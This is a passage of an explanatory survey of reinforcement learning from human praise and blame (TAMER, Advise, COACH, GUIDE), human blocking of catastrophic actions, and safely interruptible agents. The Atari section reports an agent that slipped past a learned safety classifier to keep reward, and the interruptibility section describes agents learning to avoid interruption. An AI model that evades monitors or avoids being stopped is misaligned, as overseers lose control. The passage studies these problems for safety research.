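- by stepping forward and back for ever, 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50

An agent that maximises total reward will never finish, even though each of the user's signals was sensible. A TAMER agent compares a predicted reward of 1 for stepping forward with 0 for stepping back, so it walks to the goal.

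A penalty of −1 for stepping back cuts the value of the loop to 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, or about 0.5, so walking to the goal becomes better. A penalty of −0.5 is too mild, because the loop is still worth about 25. Some loop on the path remains better than walking to the goal until the penalty exceeds about 0.97, so the user would have to blame each step back almost as strongly as they praise each step forward. Without penalties, the final step into the goal would need a reward of almost 50 to outweigh the loop. Lowering the discount factor helps only below about 0.62. At Sophie's value of 0.75, a loop would still be better than walking to the goal.

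Designers seem to have avoided this problem without identifying it. Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier systems trained by people used unusually low discount factors, such as 0.7 for Cobot. One system used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13% of its value.

### How often people create loops

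In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) tested whether real trainers create such loops. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. The program learned to predict each trainer's rewards, as in TAMER, but planned ahead using a randomly assigned discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

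Training counted as successful if the robot reached the water five times within 300 steps. Among the 42 trainers, success became less common as the discount factor rose, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). The researchers searched the learned reward models for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of the 42. Half of the trainers who gave more blame than praise had created such a loop.

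Some trainers adapted. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more blame than praise, the reverse of the usual bias. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, noticed that it hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key seemed to work. This was a reasonable conclusion, since blame does break loops, but the far-sighted robots still did worse.

Knox and Stone also reused the reward models of the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. They kept each model fixed and let a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the reward it predicted. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible score at a discount factor of 1, as did 18 of them at 0.99. Every agent collected more predicted reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, although the agents did worse at the task. The people had trained short-sighted agents and might have treated far-sighted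 ones differently, but this limitation doesn't apply to the grid experiment.

Training with blame alone, the remedy mentioned in the section on Sophie, would prevent such loops, but the agent may end the episode in the wrong way. If every step gives a reward of −1, the three-step walk to the goal has a discounted return of −2.97, while falling into a pit one step away has a return of −1. Blame-only training therefore works if the goal is the only way to end the episode, but otherwise it can teach the agent to fail quickly.

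### Extra rewards that cannot create a profitable loop

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards based on potentials, the kind that couldn't help at the hospital junction, never change which policies are optimal. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, moving from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The guarantee holds for any task reward and environment. If the extra rewards don't have this form, there is some environment and task reward for which every policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is suboptimal without them.

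Such rewards prevent the agent from gaining reward by going in loops, because the potentials cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second, after discounting, subtracts it. After n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the agent goes on for ever, and is zero if the agent reaches a goal with a potential of zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

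In the three-step example, the designer could set each potential to minus the number of steps left, giving the start −3 and the goal 0. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and stepping back from there earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. The discounted total is 3 whether the agent walks to the goal or steps forward and back forever, so any positive task reward for reaching the goal makes walking there the better choice.

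Spontaneous praise doesn't meet this condition. To meet it, the user would have to take back almost exactly the reward they had given whenever the agent retraced its steps, for every possible loop. People who mostly give praise don't do that. They also tend to expect more as the agent improves, so the same move earns different rewards at different times.

Even a user who could follow the formula couldn't train a TAMER agent by adding up these rewards. The task reward still determines which policy is optimal, and TAMER has no task reward. Every policy would therefore earn the same total, and the agent wouldn't learn to prefer the goal.

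### Whether people mean rewards as incentives or messages

People may create loops because they don't expect the learner to try to accumulate praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of using feedback. Someone who uses rewards as reinforcement expects the learner to maximise them, so they should avoid rewarding loops. Loops don't matter if the person uses rewards as communication, because they expect the learner to understand "that was right" or "that was wrong".

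In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. Each person saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible step on the grid. They responded to each move on a scale from −1 ("a mild but uncomfortable shock") to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that went up the path and back through the garden. The total averaged 1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

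The participants fell into two main groups of 17 people each, with five left over. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded dogs for being on the path even when they were walking away from the house. Only one person's feedback looked suitable for a learner that maximises rewards.

The second group would be a problem for TAMER too. If the user praises steps towards the house and steps away from it equally, a short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer either direction. An agent that ignores the future won't seek out loops, but it still needs feedback that distinguishes the right action from the wrong one.

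Most people (92%) said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. This makes it less likely that people gave these rewards because they assumed dogs don't care about future treats, although someone could believe a dog has this preference and still doubt that it would work out how to exploit the loop.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days and saw it walk the loop on the last. The dog's moves were the same for everyone and improved until they were perfect on days six and seven. The average total reward for the loop was still positive, at 0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave the dog a positive total for walking it. The figures were lower partly because people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as training went on, so some may have been trying to wean the dog off them. But people saw only one lap, and the dog never responded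 to their feedback, so they had little chance to discover that they were encouraging the wrong behaviour.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues addressed this weakness in a later article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by also having people train algorithms that actually learned from their feedback. Some algorithms treated the feedback as reward, and others treated it as a message. Across three sets of experiments, people showed a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. This supports the idea that experience with a reward-maximising learner isn't enough to make people teach in the way it needs.

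Their learner, which reads feedback as a message, considers each policy the user might want and calculates how probable the feedback so far would be if the user wanted that policy. It then takes the action most likely to be correct. In the three-step example, each +1 for stepping forward is further evidence that the user wants the agent to go forward, and the agent gains nothing by going back to collect another. TAMER predicts the user's reward without reasoning about what the user wants, but it makes the same choice in this example.

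A learner who treats praise as a message can also keep acting on it after the praise stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who keeps writing short, clear sentences after his mentor stops praising him for it. An ordinary reward learner would eventually lose the habit, just as the Q-learning robot stopped going right once its user stopped rewarding it.

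### What a short-sighted agent cannot do

TAMER's solution leaves more work to the user, who has to teach the right action in every kind of situation because the agent doesn't represent a goal that it could reach by another route. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn where the goal is and plan its own way there.

Knox and Stone made far-sighted training work in their grid by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the water, instead of ending the task. The robot could then continue earning rewards. The same change removes the problem in the three-step example. An agent that keeps walking to the goal now earns +1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, twice as much as the loop.

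The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 trainers, and the robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as the short-sighted ones. They then blocked the usual route near the water and tested the robots that had learned the original task. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, but none with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 did. In a separate test, 18 of the 19 reached the water from all ten squares off the usual route. Part of that advantage could come from visiting more of those squares during training, but the blocked-route result is fairly direct evidence that the far-sighted robots had learned something about the goal itself.

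The program recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which would be impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated squares near the robot, the median number of steps before it first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise was again responsible, because it gave familiar squares positive values while unexplored ones stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to places it knew.

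Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. The far-sighted robot with full updates succeeded much more often when it was sent back to the start after reaching the pit or the water than when the episode ended there. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical applications and far-sighted learning for research. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) also judged TAMER better than the best far-sighted methods at the time on many complex tasks, but noted that far-sighted methods demand less of the trainer when they work.

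### What later systems kept and replaced

The original TAMER agents relied on features chosen by a designer. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and Lawhern, 2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network that could learn from the images on a screen. With 15 minutes of feedback, the agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than the people who trained it. Deep TAMER still predicts the user's feedback, spreads it over recent behaviour and chooses actions without looking ahead, and the user still has to teach it the right action in each situation.

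Recent systems have kept TAMER's learned model of the user's feedback more often than its decision to train on that feedback alone. *GUIDE*, for example, combines such a model with a task reward, which can teach the agent things the user's feedback doesn't cover. However, adding a task reward doesn't guarantee that the agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop of actions, because the users' scores may still not have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires.

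*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) also changes the model's training data by converting the scores into comparisons between moments that are close together in time. A user's standards can drift during a session, so a score of 0.5 may mean something different after ten minutes, but the user's preference between two recent moves is likely to be more stable. TAMER dealt with drift by giving recent feedback more weight, while COACH, another algorithm that learns from praise and blame, interprets each signal relative to the agent's current policy.

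## Advise and COACH: praise and blame read as judgements of the policy

A TAMER agent learns to predict the number a user will send, but a user who presses "good" probably has no number in mind and only means that the agent did the right thing. Two other algorithms apply the signal to the policy without treating it as a reward to predict or collect. Advise treats each signal as evidence about whether an action is right. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats it as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual choice. If a user praises a mediocre move because it is an improvement, Advise will count that praise as evidence that the move is right.

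### How Advise turns votes into a policy

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), assume that the user knows the right action but that some signals come out wrong. C is the user's assumed reliability, meaning the probability that a signal is correct. For each action in each state, d is the number of times the user has praised it minus the number of times they have blamed it. The probability that the action is right is then

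Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Suppose C is 0.8. If the user has praised an action twice, d is 2 and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the user has blamed it once, d is −1 and the probability is 1.25 / (1.25 + 5), or 0.2. With no feedback, or equal praise and blame, the probability is 0.5. Praising the action once more multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 here.

The agent also learns from the task reward. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that keeps track of how uncertain each Q-value is, so it can estimate the probability that each action is the best one. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the user's votes, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. At the hospital junction, the result might look like this:

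| Action | Agent's own policy | d | Probability from votes | Product | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 39% |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 21% |
| Right | 0.15 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 40% |

Three signals cut the chance of going left from 70% to 39%. Because the votes add nothing to the agent's reward, they can't create a reward loop. (In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counted against the others.)

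However, the correction won't last at this junction, where the designer's reward favours left. As the robot gathers experience, its own policy might come to give left a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. Even with the same votes, it would then go left 93% of the time. So Advise is better suited to a user who knows a quicker way to the designer's goal than to one who wants something else.

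### Tests with sparse and wrong feedback

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program that knew the right action in each state stood in for the user, so the researchers could control how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was wrong.

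They compared Advise with three methods that convert feedback into a number. Action biasing adds the number to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action. Control sharing sometimes picks the action with the best feedback. Reward shaping adds the number to the task reward. The scores below compare the reward each agent collected over 300 games with that of an agent without feedback. Zero means no difference, and a negative score means the feedback lowered the reward.

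| Simulated feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of actions, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions, 80% right | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
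| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Every action, 55% right | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise had the best score in six of the eight tests, and nearly useless feedback barely hurt its performance. With C at 0.55, one "good" raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.55, so the agent relies on its own experience.

But the researchers gave Advise the true value of C each time, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. Those methods might have coped better with settings chosen for an unreliable user. The practical advantage of Advise is that it has only one number to set, which doesn't depend on the size of the task. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, but the other three methods made almost no difference. The influence of those three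 methods faded at a fixed rate, regardless of how much the agent still had to learn.

Advise keeps a separate count for every state, so it doesn't work for a robot arm that never returns to exactly the same position. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the count with a neural network that estimates whether an action is right, even in states the user has never judged. In tests on a simulated arm, averaged over 100 random settings, an agent using this network scored 16% higher than one without feedback when the simulated feedback was perfect. When the feedback was 75% or 60% correct, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

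### When C is too high

In one test, the simulated user was right 80% of the time and responded to half the actions. Setting C too low, at 0.55, removed most of the benefit, while setting it too high, at 1.0, made the agents learn faster than the correct value did. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a bad policy, especially if feedback is rare.

Frequent feedback probably protected the agents from the user's mistakes. If the user's errors are independent, a single vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, but a majority of nine votes has only a 2% chance. An agent that gets one or two votes per action lacks this protection. With C at 0.99, one mistaken "bad" lowers an action's probability to 0.01, and a second lowers it to about 0.0001. The agent then hardly ever takes that action, so the user has little chance to praise it and undo the mistake.

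People's errors probably aren't independent either. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), note that somebody who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If a user repeats the same mistaken "bad" five times, the agent treats one misunderstanding as five separate pieces of evidence, and even a C of 0.8 brings the probability that the action is good down to 0.1%.

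### Human teachers and their silence

Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise's formula with 26 volunteers, setting C at 0.7. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then used each person's judgements to guide a new agent through 1,000 games. In the first round, they gave no instructions about silence. In the second, they told half the volunteers that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would mean Pac-Man could have done better.

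| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, partly because the simulated teacher was poor. It accepted only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad, while people accepted several good strategies. Pac-Man also stood still after each move, which made judging easy. The experiment shows that people can supply useful votes, but not that they can do so while a live agent keeps moving and changing.

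On average, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time. Counting silence as praise improved learning, even for those who had heard that silence meant the opposite. It might have helped whatever the volunteers meant by silence, because the recorded games contained better-than-random play, and labelling every move in them as good also worked better than labelling every move as bad. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people are silent when they are satisfied.

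Telling people that silence meant "no mistake" made their feedback less useful. They could stay silent about reasonable moves, so they may have given less of the praise that the agent could have used. Tiredness in the second round doesn't explain this well, because the other group's scores barely fell.

A program can also learn what silence means for each user. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes SABL, an algorithm that can estimate how often a user gives explicit praise and blame. Suppose a user praises 30% of right actions, blames 90% of wrong ones and otherwise says nothing. Silence then follows 70% of right actions but only 10% of wrong ones, so each silence makes the odds that the action was right seven times higher. If a user instead praises 90% of right actions and blames 30% of wrong ones, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was wrong.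 Neither inference holds if the user has left the room.

### The same move, praised and then blamed

Both Advise and TAMER assume that a user's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. The virtual-dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, mentioned in the section on Sophie, contradicts this. The researchers told participants that their dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing a green area. A bad dog walked straight through the green area, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After two runs like this, every dog took the detour.

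Participants rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had always been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. Ratings varied a lot, but the difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant.

This is awkward for Advise, because a user who praises the detour ten times while the dog is improving has to blame it ten times later just to bring its probability back to 0.5.

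COACH instead treats the signal as an estimate of the advantage, or how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) averages the Q-values of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Suppose the user at the hospital junction values going right at 1, waiting at 0.4 and going left at 0. If the robot goes left 90% of the time and takes each of the other actions 5% of the time, V is 0.07 and waiting has an advantage of 0.33. Once the robot goes right 90% of the time and takes each of the others 5% of the time, V is 0.92 and waiting has an advantage of −0.52. So a user who praised waiting at first and blamed it later would be giving consistent feedback.

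The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. A dog that always takes the detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of that step is zero. But people gave it −18.3, which is at least as harsh as their rating of the dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the dog's path with the correct route as well as with its past behaviour, or become impatient with its lack of progress.

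### How COACH changes the policy

An ordinary actor-critic agent estimates the advantage from its rewards. COACH needs no such estimate, because the user's signal, f, takes its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine it. The gradient, ∇π, is the direction to change those numbers to make the action more likely. A positive f moves them in that direction, and a negative f moves them the other way. Dividing by π stops frequent actions from gaining an advantage just because they receive more signals.

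Suppose the agent has three equally likely actions, with one preference number for each, and the learning rate is 0.3. Feedback of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 33% to 40%, while feedback of −1 lowers it to 27%. With no feedback, f is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

A COACH agent's behaviour therefore doesn't change when the user gives no feedback after a success, unlike in Q-learning, so the user can stop praising the agent once it has learned the task.

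An established habit is harder to break. If the robot goes left 90% of the time, a single −1 for going left lowers this only to 89.6%. A single +1 for going right lowers it to 85.6%, a change about ten times as large, but the user can't give it until the robot goes right. For their physical robot, the researchers used a variant of the update that changes the preferences directly. Here, a −1 for going left would lower the probability of going left to 87%.

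### Five behaviours on a physical robot

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also reports a trial on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds: forward, backward, turning either way and doing nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller. The robot learned to:

- approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
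- hide from the ball
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- go to the cylinder

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including the time spent checking that it worked.

The controller could send +1, −1 or +4. The +1 and −1 signals mainly affected very recent actions, with the credit halving about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so one press rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session. To teach the last behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot could find the cylinder without the ball.

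TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the other two. It tended to forget earlier lessons, and the researchers built a case to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

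TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying still. The single reward was smaller, so the program lowered its prediction until moving forward had the higher predicted reward. The small positive reward therefore discouraged staying still. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely, so users can praise the agent less as it improves without discouraging what it does well.

This trial provides little evidence about untrained users. The only trainer had helped to design COACH and used techniques suited to it, and the paper gives no success rates. TAMER's failure to learn when the trainer used the ball as a lure was also predictable, because its settings assigned credit only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

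### When users don't judge improvement

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) describes a test of COACH, TAMER and Q-learning with three kinds of simulated feedback. The agent had to cross a grid of 40 squares while avoiding six of them.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail | Learned more slowly than Q-learning, and only with credit for earlier actions |
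| Praise for each correct action | Did badly because of reward loops | Learned best | Learned almost as well as TAMER |
| The advantage, sent half of the time | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

COACH was the only algorithm that could learn from all three kinds of feedback. With the third kind, it performed consistently once at least 30% of actions received a signal, while TAMER needed at least 60% to settle on a good policy. But the simulated user calculated the advantage exactly, which no person can do, and the designer had to change a setting for the first kind. That setting passes credit back to earlier actions, and it can make learning unstable if a user sends signals constantly.

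Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a more basic weakness in the original COACH, which doesn't discount later feedback. If the feedback is ordinary rewards, the agent may pass up a large reward now for a slightly larger total much later, even when the task calls for the quicker one. They also show that COACH can settle on a poor policy when the user only marks actions as right or wrong.

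Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each signal by a discount factor that shrinks as the episode goes on. They proved that it converges whether the signals are rewards, right-or-wrong marks or advantages. But the proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes that an agent following the user's policy earns a 1 at every future step. If the task ends at the goal, the 1s end too, and the agent may earn more by going back and forth, as in the three-step example in the section on TAMER. This may be why Q-learning worked well with such marks in Shah and colleagues' test but not in Wang's.

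### Live ratings since 2024

*GUIDE* returned to treating the user's signal as a reward, and tested this with far more people than COACH did. Fifty adults with no training in the algorithm or the tasks each rated agents for ten minutes per game. In two maze games, agents trained with these ratings reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained without human feedback, and matched them in half the training time. In a bowling game, the ratings made little difference.

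*GUIDE* also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the mazes. Some of that gap may come from the task reward, which Deep TAMER didn't use. *GUIDE* includes no comparison with COACH or Advise, so the result doesn't show that ratings work better as rewards than as judgements of the policy. The maze games also lasted at most 15 seconds, which limited what an agent could gain from a reward loop.

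*Pref-GUIDE* used the same people's ratings and found that they often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, especially in the mazes. Its explanation, which resembles COACH's, is that people praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. But its plots don't show when people gave each rating, so lapses of attention could account for some of the inconsistency.

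To limit the effect of such shifts, the program compares only moments that are close together, as described in the section on TAMER. Each five-second window contains ten short clips, which give 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program records a tie.

With one person's ratings, this method improved on *GUIDE* only when the feedback was good. Combining many users' reward models worked more reliably, and in the harder games it beat rewards designed by experts. Combining them helps when everyone wants the same thing, as they presumably did in these games. But if one user wants an unusual correction, such as keeping one robot out of one corridor, the other users' feedback could outweigh theirs.

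## Blocking and penalising dangerous actions in Atari games

Rewards and penalties usually arrive after the agent has acted, which is too late if a single mistake could injure somebody. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a way for a person to intervene before the agent acts. The person checks every action the agent proposes, replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one, and attaches a large negative reward. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then takes over. The scheme combines a direct policy change, which prevents the harm, with a negative reward, which discourages the agent from proposing the action again.

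### How the scheme works

While a person is watching, the program repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person lets it through or, if it would be catastrophic, sends a safe action to the game instead.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward.
4. The program stores the screen, the proposed action and the person's decision.

This phase lasted about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so the person could keep up. The researchers trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block anything that looked even slightly suspicious, accepting some needless blocks to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The game then ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker checking every action.

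Nothing an agent does in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. They picked outcomes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Saunders and Sastry watched the agents themselves, so the results don't show how well untrained users would do.

| Game | Catastrophe | No oversight | Penalty without blocking | Blocking and penalty |
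|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | Far fewer, but never stopped | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | Far fewer, but never stopped | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 | Far fewer, but never stopped | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

The agents also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong Blocker worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the scheme cut deaths from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, ten million frames would still include about a thousand deaths.

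### Why the classifier failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this trick, so the Blocker had to stop an agent that could earn more points by evading it.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent started moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others on the screen, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. When the Blocker missed a death, the agent also received no penalty, so it kept all the extra points.

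Part of the problem was that the Blocker had learned from the agent's early play, which didn't include every way of dying that the agent found later. But the person had also mislabelled some frames. When the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

### What the penalty and the block each do

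An agent cannot learn from a penalty for an action until it has tried that action or something similar. Even then, one accident may not be enough. Suppose a dangerous action has a Q-value of 1.0, the safe alternative has 0.6, and an accident ends the run with a reward of −10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the agent has to cause four accidents before the dangerous action's Q-value drops below 0.6. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders adds that an agent may later forget what it learned from accidents, because it stops having them.

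Blocking solves this problem because the program can penalise the agent for attempting a dangerous action, before an accident happens. But blocking without a penalty does little to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the Pong paddle is just above the forbidden zone and the person replaces "down" with "up". If the program records the action that took place, it updates the value of "up" and leaves the value of "down" unchanged. If it records the action the agent proposed, it credits "down" with the result of "up", so the two actions seem equally good. In both cases the agent may keep proposing "down".

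*Trial without Error* compares blocking plus penalties with penalties alone, but it has no test of blocking alone. The penalty-only agents started with a person blocking their catastrophic actions, as in the full scheme. After that, they received penalties but nobody blocked them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agents still went on causing them. (The Space Invaders comparison is weaker, because the algorithm limited every reward to between −1 and +1, so a penalty could cancel only one success.)

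To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was protecting it.

| Trained Pong agent | Attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, chooses actions at random according to its policy | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always takes the most probable action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, chooses at random according to its policy | 0.003 |
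| Learning switched off, always takes the most probable action | 0 |

If random choices were the main cause, always taking the most probable action should have reduced the attempts, but it made them more frequent. Switching off learning did reduce them. The agent therefore seems to have been forgetting to avoid catastrophic actions as it continued to learn, and the probability it gave one sometimes rose as high as 0.3. A penalty might be enough for an agent that no longer learns, at least in a game as simple as Pong, but an agent that keeps learning also needs the block.

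Evidence on blocking alone comes from other simulations. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a safety filter overrode a simulated ship's controls during training whenever a collision was imminent. The researchers tested the agents among stationary obstacles with the filter switched off. Agents trained without any penalty avoided collisions in 23% of episodes, while those penalised whenever the filter overrode them avoided collisions in 94%. A penalty based on the ship's own readings of nearby obstacles worked better still. An agent may therefore need a penalty if the block will later be removed, though the block doesn't have to trigger that penalty.

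Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a smaller decline in a strategy game where the agent ordered units to collect resources. During training, the program let the agent select only squares that held a unit it could command, and it earned 40 points per game on every size of map. Without the block, the trained agent earned 34 points on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where it sent about 150 orders per game to invalid squares. It had learned useful behaviour but still relied on the block to prevent invalid orders.

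### Safely interruptible agents

Sometimes a person interrupts an agent for reasons unrelated to the quality of its decisions, and the agent should not learn anything from this. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside even on dry days. An agent is safely interruptible if its own choices eventually become the ones that would be best without interruptions.

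Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of the next state. As in the hospital corridor, Q-learning uses the value of the best action in that state, even when a person forces a worse one. SARSA's update uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually follows, so the low value of a forced action lowers the estimated value of the action that led there.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a small example. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also earn 1 and move to a second state, where it earns another 1 unless a person interrupts and forces an action worth 0. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if the person interrupts at least half the time. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and moves, while SARSA learns to stay where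 nobody interrupts it.

The guarantee for Q-learning needs several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while choosing the best-looking action more and more of the time.
- An interruption changes the agent's action but not the rewards that define the task.
- The designer's reward is correct.
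- The interruption sometimes fails at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

The last condition is needed because an agent cannot learn what an action leads to if a person always blocks it. One schedule in the proof lets the emergency button fail with probability 1/log t at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller constant would make failures rarer, but they would continue for as long as the agent kept learning. *Trial without Error* requires that every catastrophe be blocked, so this guarantee doesn't cover its blocks.

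SARSA can also ignore interruptions, while remaining an on-policy method, if the program replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, therefore argue that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its objective includes their effect, rather than on whether it is on-policy or off-policy.

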